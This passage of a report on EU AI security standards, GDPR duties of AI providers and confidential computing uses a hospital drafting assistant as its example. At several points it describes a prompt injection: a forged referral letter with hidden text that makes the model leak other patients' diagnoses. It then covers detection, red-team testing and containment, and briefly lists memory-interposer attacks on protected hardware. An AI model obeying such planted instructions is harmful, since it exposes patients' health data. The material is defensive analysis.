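The CEN-CENELEC draft has separate subclauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five classes of attack in Article 15(5), from data poisoning to model flaws. "Control" here means a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack over time, which is narrower than its meaning in ISO/IEC 27001. A short additional subclause covers threats to generative models.

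The cell for detecting data poisoning applies to the forged letter in the hospital's store, because the draft's definition of data poisoning includes poisoned data used during inference or retrieval. The draft's scope describes data poisoning more narrowly, as manipulation of the training dataset, which would leave out a letter that never enters training. A detection measure identifies an attack or an attempted one, for example by monitoring data for unusual characteristics or the system for unexpected behaviour.

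The seller could meet this goal by having software check each incoming letter. The software could compare the sender with the hospital's list of known practices, look for text that a human reader cannot see, and compare doses with those in the patient's other letters. If a forged letter doubled the dose of a blood thinner, the software would hold the letter back until someone had phoned the practice. It would also hold back some genuine letters, because doctors often change doses for good reasons. If 400 letters arrived each day and the software held back 2% of them, staff would have eight to investigate.

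The hospital would need other measures for the neighbouring cells. It could prevent some forgeries by accepting letters only through an authenticated channel. Once it found a forged letter, it would respond by isolating it, and resolve the problem by deleting it and correcting any drafts that had used it. Requiring doctors to confirm every dose against the archive would control the damage from undetected forgeries.

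These examples follow CEN-CENELEC's definitions, but the paid text may require something else. Its requirements for detecting data poisoning take up less than a page, so they probably don't include a check specific to medical letters. The seller would have to work out such details and justify them.

### Tests, alternatives and conventional security

The testing clause covers poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and the exploitation of models or algorithms. It also includes red-team testing, in which people imitate attackers and may combine several methods. One subclause covers when to test during a system's life, and another covers how much the attacker is assumed to know. That assumption can greatly change a result, because someone with a copy of the weights can search for successful attacks much more efficiently than someone who can only send questions to the assistant.

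The subclause on acceptance criteria, which should explain when a result is good enough, may matter most to a customer. CEN-CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, but the free sample does not show whether, for example, software that detects 90 of 100 forged letters planted by testers would pass. The subclause starts and ends on a page it shares with three others, so it probably contains no detailed pass marks for each type of attack. It may leave providers to set their own.

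If a listed technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can also use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This makes sense for the seller, which did not train the original model and cannot inspect all the data that went into it. It could instead test the finished model for suspicious behaviour and restrict what the assistant can do. But the rule could also let a provider avoid an expensive measure by calling it unattainable. How well the rule works will depend on whether anyone with technical knowledge reads the justifications.

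The draft leaves conventional security to other standards, so conforming to it would provide no evidence that a service can resist the stolen-password attack. If a supervisor reads Article 15(5) as covering ordinary weaknesses that let outsiders alter an AI system, the seller will also need other evidence that it meets that part of the requirement, perhaps from the Cyber Resilience Act or an ISO/IEC 27001 audit.

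### How a standard gains legal force

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process under the AI Act. It sets requirements for how providers organise their work to comply with the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July.

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023 and amended the request in 2025, after the AI Act had become law. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body, and those bodies normally hold a formal vote on it afterwards. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June.

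The Commission reviews whether a standard reflects the law before citing it in the Official Journal. It cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and the standard applies from 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. A provider that follows it now has a presumption of conformity for quality management. The Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the provider's compliance has to disprove it.

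The presumption can still end if the European Parliament or a member state objects that a cited standard does not fully meet the legal requirements and the European Commission then restricts or withdraws the citation.

EN 18286 also shows why an international standard may not be enough. ISO/IEC 42001 already covered AI management, but the Commission concluded that it differed from the Act in its objective and its understanding of risk. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, while management standards usually treat it as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives. A company could in principle manage its business risks well while its product harmed patients.

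The new legal status of EN 18286 changes little for the hospital. A seller that follows the standard can show that it has procedures for design, testing and monitoring after sale, but the presumption of conformity does not cover the assistant's resistance to attacks.

### When the security standard might arrive

In October 2025, the two bodies aimed to have the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The security draft has probably missed that target. It went to enquiry in May 2026, and no result appears to be public. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg, lists it as still under development in July, along with the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and data quality.

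At the pace of EN 18286, prEN 18282 would become a standard in roughly January 2027 and gain legal force around April. The enquiry for EN 18286 was due to begin within weeks of the October 2025 decision. CEN-CENELEC adopted that standard about eight months later, in July 2026, and it gained legal force three months after that. An April date for prEN 18282 would give providers of systems with listed uses about eight months before their duties apply on 2 December 2027. A difficult enquiry or a critical review by the Commission would leave them less time.

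If the final text is unsuitable, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 it had no plan to do so, but said it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by the delay.

ETSI's baseline, EN 304 223, gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European Commission addressed its request to CEN and CENELEC, and the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for EN 304 223 lists no directive or regulation that it supports. A seller can still use the standard as part of its own argument that it meets Article 15(5) of the Act.

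ISO/IEC 27090, the planned international standard on threats to AI systems, was also still a draft when CEN-CENELEC cited it in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC took its definition of data poisoning from that draft with small changes, so the two documents should share some vocabulary. European bodies can adopt international standards in full, but following ISO/IEC 27090 would create a presumption of conformity only if they did so and the Commission then cited the adopted standard.

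| Document | Position | Applies to | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Adopted in December 2025 | AI models and systems generally | No presumption of conformity |
| prEN 18282 | Draft; enquiry began in May 2026 | High-risk AI systems; others may use it | None unless the Commission cites the final text |
| EN 18286 | In legal effect since 14 October 2026 | Organisations that provide AI systems | Presumption for quality management |
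| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft in May 2026 | AI systems generally | None by itself |

### Flexible wording and measurable results

Words such as "proportionate" and "appropriate" make the standards hard to enforce, because a supplier and a customer can disagree about whether protection is proportionate and be unable to settle it by reading the text. About a dozen Commission officials found a related problem when they reviewed all the AI Act drafts in February 2025. They criticised the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and the standards' structure and scope.

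The Commission's checklist for the final review requires a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests to be reproducible. The standard's requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. ETSI's baseline would meet this last condition poorly, since its first principle is about training staff. The CEN-CENELEC draft fits the checklist better because it places its organisational controls in an annex of recommendations. The rule on justified alternatives may be harder to reconcile with the checklist.

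Flexible wording makes sense because, as CEN-CENELEC point out, security techniques for AI are still developing and are not equally mature for every kind of system. A fixed list of attacks would soon be out of date, and a pass mark suited to a system that sorts emergency patients would be excessive for one that suggests meeting times. ETSI (2026) presents its baseline as a minimum for the whole life of a system, and that baseline has to work for many kinds of product.

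This justifies leaving out a universal pass mark, but not measurement. A standard could require every provider to report which attacks it tried, how often it tried them, how much the attacker knew and how many succeeded. The hospital could then compare two assistants and decide for itself whether five successes in 100 attempts were too many. The rule would still work as techniques changed, because the provider could update the attacks without changing the report's format.

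### Faster drafting

The standards bodies responded to the delays with exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft passes the enquiry, the bodies can publish it without a formal vote. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends this as a temporary way to balance speed with inclusiveness. The working groups still see each draft before the enquiry, which stays open to everyone. That answers the complaint that a few people could write a standard in secret, but if a commenter found a serious gap in the defences against forged letters, the first version could still be published with that gap. EN 18286 had a formal vote despite the new option, so the bodies do not skip the vote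 automatically.

### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about JTC 21, a committee that does not publish its minutes or say whom its experts work for. The group argued that large technology companies dominated the committee and that the public had a right to this information, because harmonised standards form part of EU law. It also wanted consultants to name their clients.

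The Commission replied in February 2026 that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules. It said that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so a 2024 judgment that gave the public access to finished standards does not cover drafts and minutes. It also rejected the claim that industry dominates the committee, JTC 21. In a 2025 questionnaire, more than half of the committee's experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities. The Commission warned that strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the companies that build AI, whose knowledge the committee needs.

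The Commission is right that industry expertise is needed, since people who have never run a large model would struggle to write useful tests for one, but publishing experts' employers would not exclude any of them. The questionnaire also measures influence poorly, because it counts people and not the hours they work or the changes they get accepted. The "independent" group might include consultants with clients in the industry, which is the kind of connection the complainant wanted disclosed.

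The Commission may monitor JTC 21's work on security less closely than its work on other subjects. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers in the committee. Five came from the AI Office unit that supervises compliance with the Act, and only one came from the unit for cybersecurity and digital privacy. The Commission described that official as less actively involved.

In April 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the court had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to documents from the drafting process. She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU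 standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness.

More openness about the committee's discussions would help customers interpret the final security standard. A researcher who knows that some defences do not work on every model could have proposed the rule on justified alternatives, but so could a company that wants to avoid paying for those defences. Minutes would show which arguments persuaded the committee, and a supervisor could consult them when a provider relied on the rule. The standard itself should become easier to obtain. Under the 2024 judgment, the hospital could ask the Commission for the text once the Official Journal had cited it, whereas today it has to buy the draft.

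## What must a provider do with customers' data under the GDPR?

The AI Act's security standard is still a draft, but the GDPR already protects personal data in prompts, uploaded files, outputs and logs. A provider that handles this data for a customer must secure it in proportion to the risk, use it only as the customer instructs, and delete or return it when the service ends. Standard contracts repeat these duties but contain exceptions, which matter most to customers with sensitive data, such as hospitals.

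### Security in proportion to the risk

Article 32 of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires controllers and processors to consider the state of the art, the cost, the kind of processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people when choosing security measures. Its examples are encryption, replacing names with codes, keeping systems confidential and resilient, restoring data after an incident, and regularly testing whether the protection works.

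The same model server may handle a question about visiting hours and a question about a patient's HIV treatment. Someone could lose their job if the treatment question leaked, so the hospital and its suppliers have to design the service to protect information that sensitive. Outputs need the same protection as the letters they draw on, because a draft reply can repeat a diagnosis word for word.

Logs are easy to overlook. Access rules may limit each doctor to her own patients' letters, but an administrator who can open the logs can read every doctor's questions. If 300 doctors each ask ten questions a day, a 30-day log holds about 90,000 prompts, many of which include a name and an illness. Keeping logs for only a week would reduce that to 21,000, but leave investigators with less evidence after an attack.

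The hospital also has to control how its own staff use AI tools. Denmark's data protection authority reported on 1 December that many organisations had notified it of employees putting citizens' data into public AI tools against internal rules (Datatilsynet's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026)). It concluded that rules and training are often not enough, and it will look for technical barriers, logging and spot checks. The municipality of Kerteminde had already limited its computers to one AI tool and banned staff from entering personal data into it. The authority closed that case without a penalty but reminded the municipality to consider technical measures. The Danish view doesn't bind a German hospital, but Article 32 is the same in both countries, so a memo telling doctors not to use personal chatbots would be a weak defence.

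### When a provider becomes a controller

Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and requires a contract with each one. The contract must limit the processor to the customer's documented instructions and commit it to confidentiality, data deletion and the security required by Article 32. It must also give the customer a say over subprocessors, the other companies the processor brings in, and let the customer carry out audits. In the hospital's case, the cloud host is the seller's subprocessor. Regulators can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 28 or 32.

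A processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use. The seller remains a processor when it fine-tunes a model on the hospital's letters, as long as the hospital asked for this and nobody else uses the result. If the seller offered the same model to other clinics, it would be using the letters for its own business. It would then need its own legal basis and one of the GDPR's narrow exceptions for health data, and the hospital would need a lawful reason to hand over the letters.

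Reviewing prompts for abuse is harder to classify. In its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), the standard contract for business customers, OpenAI calls itself a processor and promises to use personal data only to deliver the service. But it also uses API logs to enforce its own usage policies and protect other people from harm. Detecting a stolen API key is arguably part of delivering the service, but investigating whether a customer's employee is planning a crime looks more like a purpose OpenAI has chosen for itself. Under the GDPR, a provider's role depends on who actually decides why and how the data is used, whatever the contract calls the provider. A hospital should ask its provider which role it claims during abuse reviews and what legal basis it relies on.

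A hospital doctor who pastes a patient's letter into a personal ChatGPT account has disclosed it to another controller. OpenAI decides how to use the data, within the user's settings, and the hospital has no contract covering the account.

### Retention and training at OpenAI

The terms for one company's products differ more than customers might expect. The table combines OpenAI's current API terms with the ChatGPT rules described in OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

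| | Personal ChatGPT plans | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' data | Users control this in their settings | Not by default | Only if the customer opts in |
| Who controls retention | The user, by deleting chats | The customer's administrators | The customer, through the features it uses |
| Normal removal | Within 30 days of deletion | Within 30 days of deletion | Abuse logs after up to 30 days; some stored content only when the customer deletes it |
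| Reasons to keep data longer | Legal or security reasons | Legal requirements | Legal requirements, or protecting the service or other people |

OpenAI's API customers can apply for one of two stricter settings. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and outputs out of the abuse logs but still lets features store data. Zero Data Retention also stops the main text endpoints from storing responses. By default, one of those endpoints stores them for at least 30 days. Neither setting covers everything. OpenAI takes another 30 days to remove a vector store after the customer deletes it, and if the assistant calls an outside tool, the tool's operator applies its own retention rules.

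OpenAI's terms describe two replacements if it notifies a customer that a model no longer qualifies for these settings. Under "Private Retention", it keeps content in encrypted logs that no employee reviews unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. A hospital that chose zero retention to keep employees away from patient data should ask for the right to end the contract when it receives such a notice.

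Microsoft's human review of suspicious prompts is broadly similar. Anthropic's 30-day rule for its most capable models is stricter but more predictable, because a hospital that can't accept the logs knows before signing that it needs a different model.

### Storage in Europe and processing in Europe

A provider that promises to store data in Europe may still run the model elsewhere. OpenAI offers API customers both storage and processing in its European region, which covers the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland. In its British, Canadian and Japanese regions, it promises only storage, and may process content elsewhere and keep it there temporarily. European processing requires approval for one of the stricter retention settings, and costs 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026.

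OpenAI offers ChatGPT customers less processing in Europe than it offers API customers. According to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, eligible business customers can have inference on graphics chips done in Europe, while API customers can also choose Europe for processing on other machines. A hospital using ChatGPT for Healthcare should therefore ask where its files are converted to text and searched. Neither option covers what OpenAI calls system data, which includes account profiles, usage statistics and support requests that contain no customer content. If a doctor copies a patient's letter into a support request and OpenAI's staff don't notice, the request could be treated as system data and the letter sent outside Europe.

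### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can order a provider to keep data it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on 13 May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise delete. She wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The order also covered temporary chats and the outputs of paying API customers, according to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* (2025).

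OpenAI said the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to API customers without zero retention, but not to Enterprise or Edu. Business customers on Team, such as a small clinic, were therefore affected. Customers with zero retention were not affected because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve, which is a practical reason to choose that setting.

The company objected that the order broke its privacy commitments. According to Dataconomy (2025), a district judge rejected the company's arguments and pointed out that its terms of service allowed it to keep data for legal reasons. Customers had in effect accepted this exception when they signed up.

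The preservation order initially covered Europeans' chats too. If a doctor in Munich deleted a chat from her Plus account on 20 May, OpenAI would normally have erased it by 19 June, but the order required the company to keep it. The parties settled the dispute in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October. As of 26 September, OpenAI no longer had to preserve new logs. It still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests that originated in the EEA, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

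This exception depends on where a request came from, so it might not have covered a German doctor whose software supplier sent her prompts from a server in Virginia. OpenAI must also keep preserving logs from accounts tied to listed website domains, including at least two Spanish ones, wherever the users are. The agreement released OpenAI from its duty to keep other European logs but did not require it to erase them.

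Under Article 28, a processor may depart from a customer's instructions only if EU or member state law requires it. The exception in OpenAI's contract extends to any law that applies to the company, so it would cover an American court order. Narrower wording would let the customer hold OpenAI responsible for breaking the contract if it followed such an order, though it wouldn't stop a US court from issuing one.

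### When a trained model contains personal data

Deleting prompts and files may still leave personal data in the weights of a model trained on them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. Ireland's authority had requested the opinion.

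A model designed to reproduce personal data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, clearly contains personal data. Any other model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

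The board applies this standard to "any data subject", so meeting it on average across the training set isn't enough. For example, the seller's fine-tuned model would fail if it named the one patient with a rare metabolic disease when a doctor asked about the disease, even if it never repeated anything from the other 9,999 letters.

A developer can support a claim that its model is anonymous by showing how it removed personal data before training or used differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the model. Output filters help prevent people from extracting personal data through queries, but they don't protect against someone who has the model's weights. Authorities also look at tests of the model's resistance to attacks, including membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a person's record was in the training data. The EDPB warns that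 passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. If the developer's documents don't establish that the measures worked, an authority can find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

The board also expects authorities to consider more possible attacks on a public model than on one that only employees can use, which favours the hospital's assistant. But the cloud host's administrators can reach the weights directly, and the assessment must also consider people who gain access without permission. It is safest to assume that the fine-tuned model contains patient data, in which case Article 32 protects the weights as well as the letters.

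The opinion also affects customers who had no part in the training. If the original model contains personal data, an organisation that deploys it as a controller should check whether its maker obtained the data lawfully. The board gives the source of the data and any finding of infringement by an authority or a court as examples of what to check, and it expects a more thorough check where the use is riskier. A hospital can ask for a summary of the training data and search for rulings against the model maker, but it can't inspect billions of web pages. If the model is truly anonymous, unlawful training should not make its later use unlawful, though the GDPR still covers any personal data doctors type into it.

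The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same model. It is still useful because it places the burden of proof on the company that claims its model is anonymous. The German authorities later took the view that deleting personal data from weights is an unsolved problem. This makes the burden heavier, since a developer that fails the test may have to retrain the model to remove one person's data.

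### Fines against AI services

The case in which Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million began with a security failure, but the alleged violations did not include Article 32, the GDPR's security requirement. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed chat histories and the payment details of subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, including 440 users in Italy, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the authority objected that OpenAI had not reported the breach to it. It also objected to the company's legal basis for training, poor information for users and missing age checks.

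Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that operates across the EU normally answers to the authority in the country where it has its main European office. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that office on 15 February 2024, after the Italian case had begun but nine months before the fine. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court held that the case should have moved to Ireland because there was no final decision when the subsidiary was recognised. It did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

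*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, disputes this reasoning and argues that it leaves a gap in enforcement for the period when ChatGPT was launched. The concern is reasonable, because a company could move a case to another country by opening an office there during the investigation. One advantage of the court's rule is that only one authority decides, and that authority can still take up the old violations. In March, however, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found no other final decision about ChatGPT's launch from any European authority.

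Two other Italian cases also mainly concerned issues other than security. EDPB's *AI*, a notice about the April 2025 fine on the maker of the chatbot Replika, lists violations of the rules on legal basis, transparency and design, but no violation of Article 32. The €158,000 fine on Character.AI mainly concerned the protection of minors and delays in complying, according to OECD's *Italian Privacy Authority Fines Character.AI for Data Protection and Child Safety Failures* (2026).

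Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies and often works without fines. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss new AI products with the regulator before launch. These discussions can prevent harm early. Cross-Border Data Forum credits the commission with getting Meta to pause its AI training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year. But private discussions create no precedent that a hospital could use to learn what Article 32 requires of a language model.

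Cases against ordinary software suppliers are a better guide for the seller. France fined Nexpublica €1.7 million under Article 32 for neglecting basic security in a system that held data revealing people's disabilities, according to the EDPB's *Data breach*. In Sweden, intruders reached records on 2.2 million people at the IT company Miljödata and went unnoticed for three days, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Swedish regulator fines Miljödata SEK 1.8 million over security shortcomings*. The SEK 1.8 million fine came to less than one krona per person, and the company could still appeal when the report appeared in October. Two municipalities and a region remained under review, so a fine on a hospital's supplier may not end the hospital's own case.

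### The hospital's contract

Suppose the cloud host offers the seller terms like those in OpenAI's standard contract. The seller must impose on the host the same data protection duties it owes the hospital, so a weak term in the host's contract would soon affect the hospital too.

| Subject | Standard term | What the hospital should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | None intended, unless users include it unexpectedly | Patient letters listed as health data, with specific safeguards |
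| Departing from instructions | Whenever any applicable law requires it | Only when EU or member state law requires it |
| New subprocessors | 30 days to object; if talks fail, either side may end the contract | Longer notice and help with moving to another host |
| Audits | Once a year at the customer's expense; a summary of audit reports may replace them where the law allows | Results of simulated attacks, repeated after each change of model |
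| Deletion | Return or deletion when the contract ends | A deadline for every copy, including logs, fine-tuning data and the adapted weights |

The term on sensitive data is the most urgent. A hospital that routinely sends diagnoses cannot plausibly call them unexpected, and after a breach a supplier could argue that it never agreed to protect health data. The standard contract also makes the customer responsible for settings such as retention periods, so the seller should record which settings it chose and who may change them.

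### The hospital's impact assessment

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, such as large-scale use of health data. The hospital must carry out the assessment, with advice from its data protection officer. Suppliers must help, but an assessment written entirely by a supplier would probably understate that supplier's weaknesses.

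The hospital first describes where each copy of a letter goes and why. It then checks whether the assistant needs all that data. This check is another reason to limit each search to one patient's letters.

Next, the hospital assesses what could happen to patients and chooses measures. For the logs, it could require encryption, deletion after seven days and a second person's approval before anyone reads them. For the hidden instruction, it could have testers plant 100 malicious letters among invented records and count how many drafts disclose another patient's data. If a high risk remained, the hospital would have to consult its data protection authority before going live. The authority normally has up to eight weeks to reply.

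Fine-tuning is the hardest part to justify, because it may leave patient data in the model's weights just to make drafts match the hospital's style. The hospital could instead delete the adapted weights and the training copy of the letters, return to the original model, and put a few invented sample letters in the system prompt. The drafts might read slightly less like the hospital's own letters, but the hospital could then delete a patient's data on request.

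## Can data stay encrypted while a model processes it?

The hospital's contract limits what the cloud host may do with patient letters, but it cannot stop an administrator from reading them. Ordinary encryption prevents this only until the model server decrypts the letters to answer a question. Confidential computing reduces the exposure by decrypting data only inside memory that the host's staff should be unable to read. It slows processing only slightly on current chips, but researchers have broken it several times since 2025.

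### Who holds the keys

When a doctor sends a question, her browser and the gateway use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, then encrypt the traffic with it. Someone who taps the line gets ciphertext, though its size and timing can still leak information. This protection ends at the gateway, which has the key and can decrypt the traffic. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a description of the company's cloud service for AI requests from its devices, warns that such a machine can end up logging thousands of readable requests while engineers troubleshoot it.

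A host typically encrypts each database on disk with a data key, and encrypts the data keys with a master key kept in a separate key-management service. A thief who steals a disk can't read the data, but if the host controls the master key, an administrator with access to the key service still can.

Many hosts therefore offer customer-managed keys. The hospital controls the master key, can see when the service uses it and can withdraw it. This control is most useful when a contract ends, because the hospital can destroy the key and make every copy encrypted under it unreadable, including backups the host forgot to delete.

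Customer-managed keys do not hide data from a running model. For the assistant to work, the hospital has to let the service use its key all day. When a doctor asks about a patient, the retrieval store decrypts the relevant passages and sends them to the model server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the prompt, the output and the weights are all readable there to anyone with enough control over the machine. If an intruder copies the server's memory before the hospital withdraws its key, the intruder keeps the passages.

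### Inside a protected machine

Confidential computing moves the boundary of trust from the host's staff to the chips. With Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, the chips on which most large models run, a request goes through these steps:

1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system never receives. The GPU starts in a matching mode, and the chips encrypt whatever travels between processor and GPU or from one GPU to another.
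2. The processor computes a hash of the software loaded at launch and signs it with a key that traces back to Intel. The GPU supplies a similar report that traces back to Nvidia. These signed reports are the hardware attestation.
3. The customer's software checks the signatures and compares the hash with that of the program it expects. If they differ, it sends nothing.
4. If they match, the customer's software encrypts the question so that only the protected machine can decrypt it. A model maker can run the same check before releasing the key to its weights.
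5. The model computes on readable text inside the protected memory, and the machine encrypts the answer for its journey back.
6. The software deletes the question, the passages and the answer.

The chips do not enforce the deletion. Attestation proves that a program is unaltered, but an unaltered program can still log every prompt. Someone the customer trusts therefore has to examine the program and confirm that its hash matches the one in the attestation.

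### Two versions of Private Cloud Compute

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips. It removed the tools administrators normally use to log in to a running server and left out general-purpose logging. The server deletes a user's data after sending the response. It also generates new random disk keys at every restart, so nobody can decrypt anything an earlier session left on the disk.

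Apple publishes hashes of all the software the servers run in a log that it cannot alter unnoticed. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested software appears in the log. Researchers can inspect the software itself once Apple publishes it, which Apple promises to do within 90 days of the log entry. A flawed version could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders could examine it.

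The design also makes it hard for an attacker to target one person. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and each device encrypts its request for only a small group of servers. An attacker who secretly took over one server would see a small, essentially random share of requests and could not steer a particular minister's questions to that server.

In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, as Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes.

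| | Apple's own servers | Servers at Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Apple's | Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip |
| Physical control | Apple | Google |
| Basis of attestation | Apple's hardware | For sensitive components, at least two independent vendors |
| Checks on hardware | Apple images and certifies each server, with an outside observer | A tamper-evident ledger of every machine in the service |
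| Introduction | 2024 | 2026, with protections phased in during a summer preview |

Requiring two independent vendors should prevent someone with only a stolen Intel signing key from impersonating a server. Apple also says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to stop people with privileged access, so it extends its ban on administrator access to Google's host software.

Attestation cannot show how a server was handled before it entered service, so customers need more conventional evidence of that. Apple (2026) has published a SOC 3 report, the public counterpart of a SOC 2 report, on the system that prepares Private Cloud Compute servers. The report covers May 2025 to April 2026.

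Apple built the service for its own features, so the hospital's assistant would need a host that rents out confidential machines. Google Cloud's documentation describes such machines with Nvidia's H100 GPU and Intel processors, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). The seller would then have to supply most of what Apple added, including the public log, the deletion routine and the ban on administrator logins.

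### What it costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same models with protection on and off on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. For a model with 229 billion parameters, protection reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. The loss was greater on eight because more GPUs had to exchange encrypted intermediate results.

Protection slows poorly configured software far more. Each command from the processor to the GPU took about 16 microseconds with protection and 3.5 without. In a synthetic test, producing one token (a word or part of a word) for each of eight simultaneous requests required about 181 commands, and protection made this step take 2.4 times as long. When the researchers bundled the commands and sent them together, the slowdown fell to 4%. Standard serving software on a single GPU lost 35 to 39% of its throughput because it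 waited for each token to come back before scheduling more work. After the researchers corrected this, the loss was below 1%.

The slowdown also depends on the workload. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, the large model lost 14% of its throughput when answers were 256 tokens long, 10% at 512 and 1% at 2,048. The encrypted exchange that slows the model happens mostly while it reads the prompt, so a longer answer spreads the delay over more output. The hospital's replies to family doctors are short, so its host might lose about a tenth of its throughput and need 11 servers instead of ten. Training large models on eight GPUs took 10 to 13% longer in the better configurations.

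*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025), an earlier study of the H100, found speed losses of 4 to 8%, which shrank with longer prompts and more simultaneous requests. Speed is therefore a weak reason for a host to refuse confidential computing. Both studies measured the slowdown, and Asad and Grunseid state that they did not test whether the protection holds.

### What the hospital would still have to trust

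The hospital would have to trust Intel and Nvidia to design their chips well and guard their signing keys. It would also have to trust whoever examined the software and whoever checks the attestation. If the seller's application does that check, a careless seller could switch it off after an error without the doctors noticing.

A bigger practical problem is that the protected machine may contain only the model. The search function also has to read patient letters, and the seller's application handles the question and the draft. If those run on ordinary servers, the host's administrators can read the letters. A gateway that decrypts requests before passing them on creates the same weakness. The hospital should ask for a diagram showing where each component decrypts data. A host audited under C5:2026 should be able to supply this for the components it runs.

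Confidential computing does not protect against a hidden instruction in a referral letter. The model would read the instruction inside protected memory, follow it, and return an encrypted draft containing other patients' diagnoses, and the attestation would remain valid throughout.

### Physical attacks on protected memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's memory module and its slot. All three exploit the fact that server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an attacker who has seen a value once can recognise it later. Early versions of Intel's protection for personal computers used a stronger method that avoided this, but they covered only a small amount of memory. That method would slow down a server with a terabyte of memory.

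| Attack | Method | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Records ciphertext and builds a dictionary of known values | Intel's SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory |
| Battering RAM | Makes two addresses lead to the same memory, so that an attacker can read or replace data | Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV on DDR4 servers |
| TEE.fail | Records ciphertext on newer DDR5 memory | Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and, indirectly, Nvidia's Confidential Computing |

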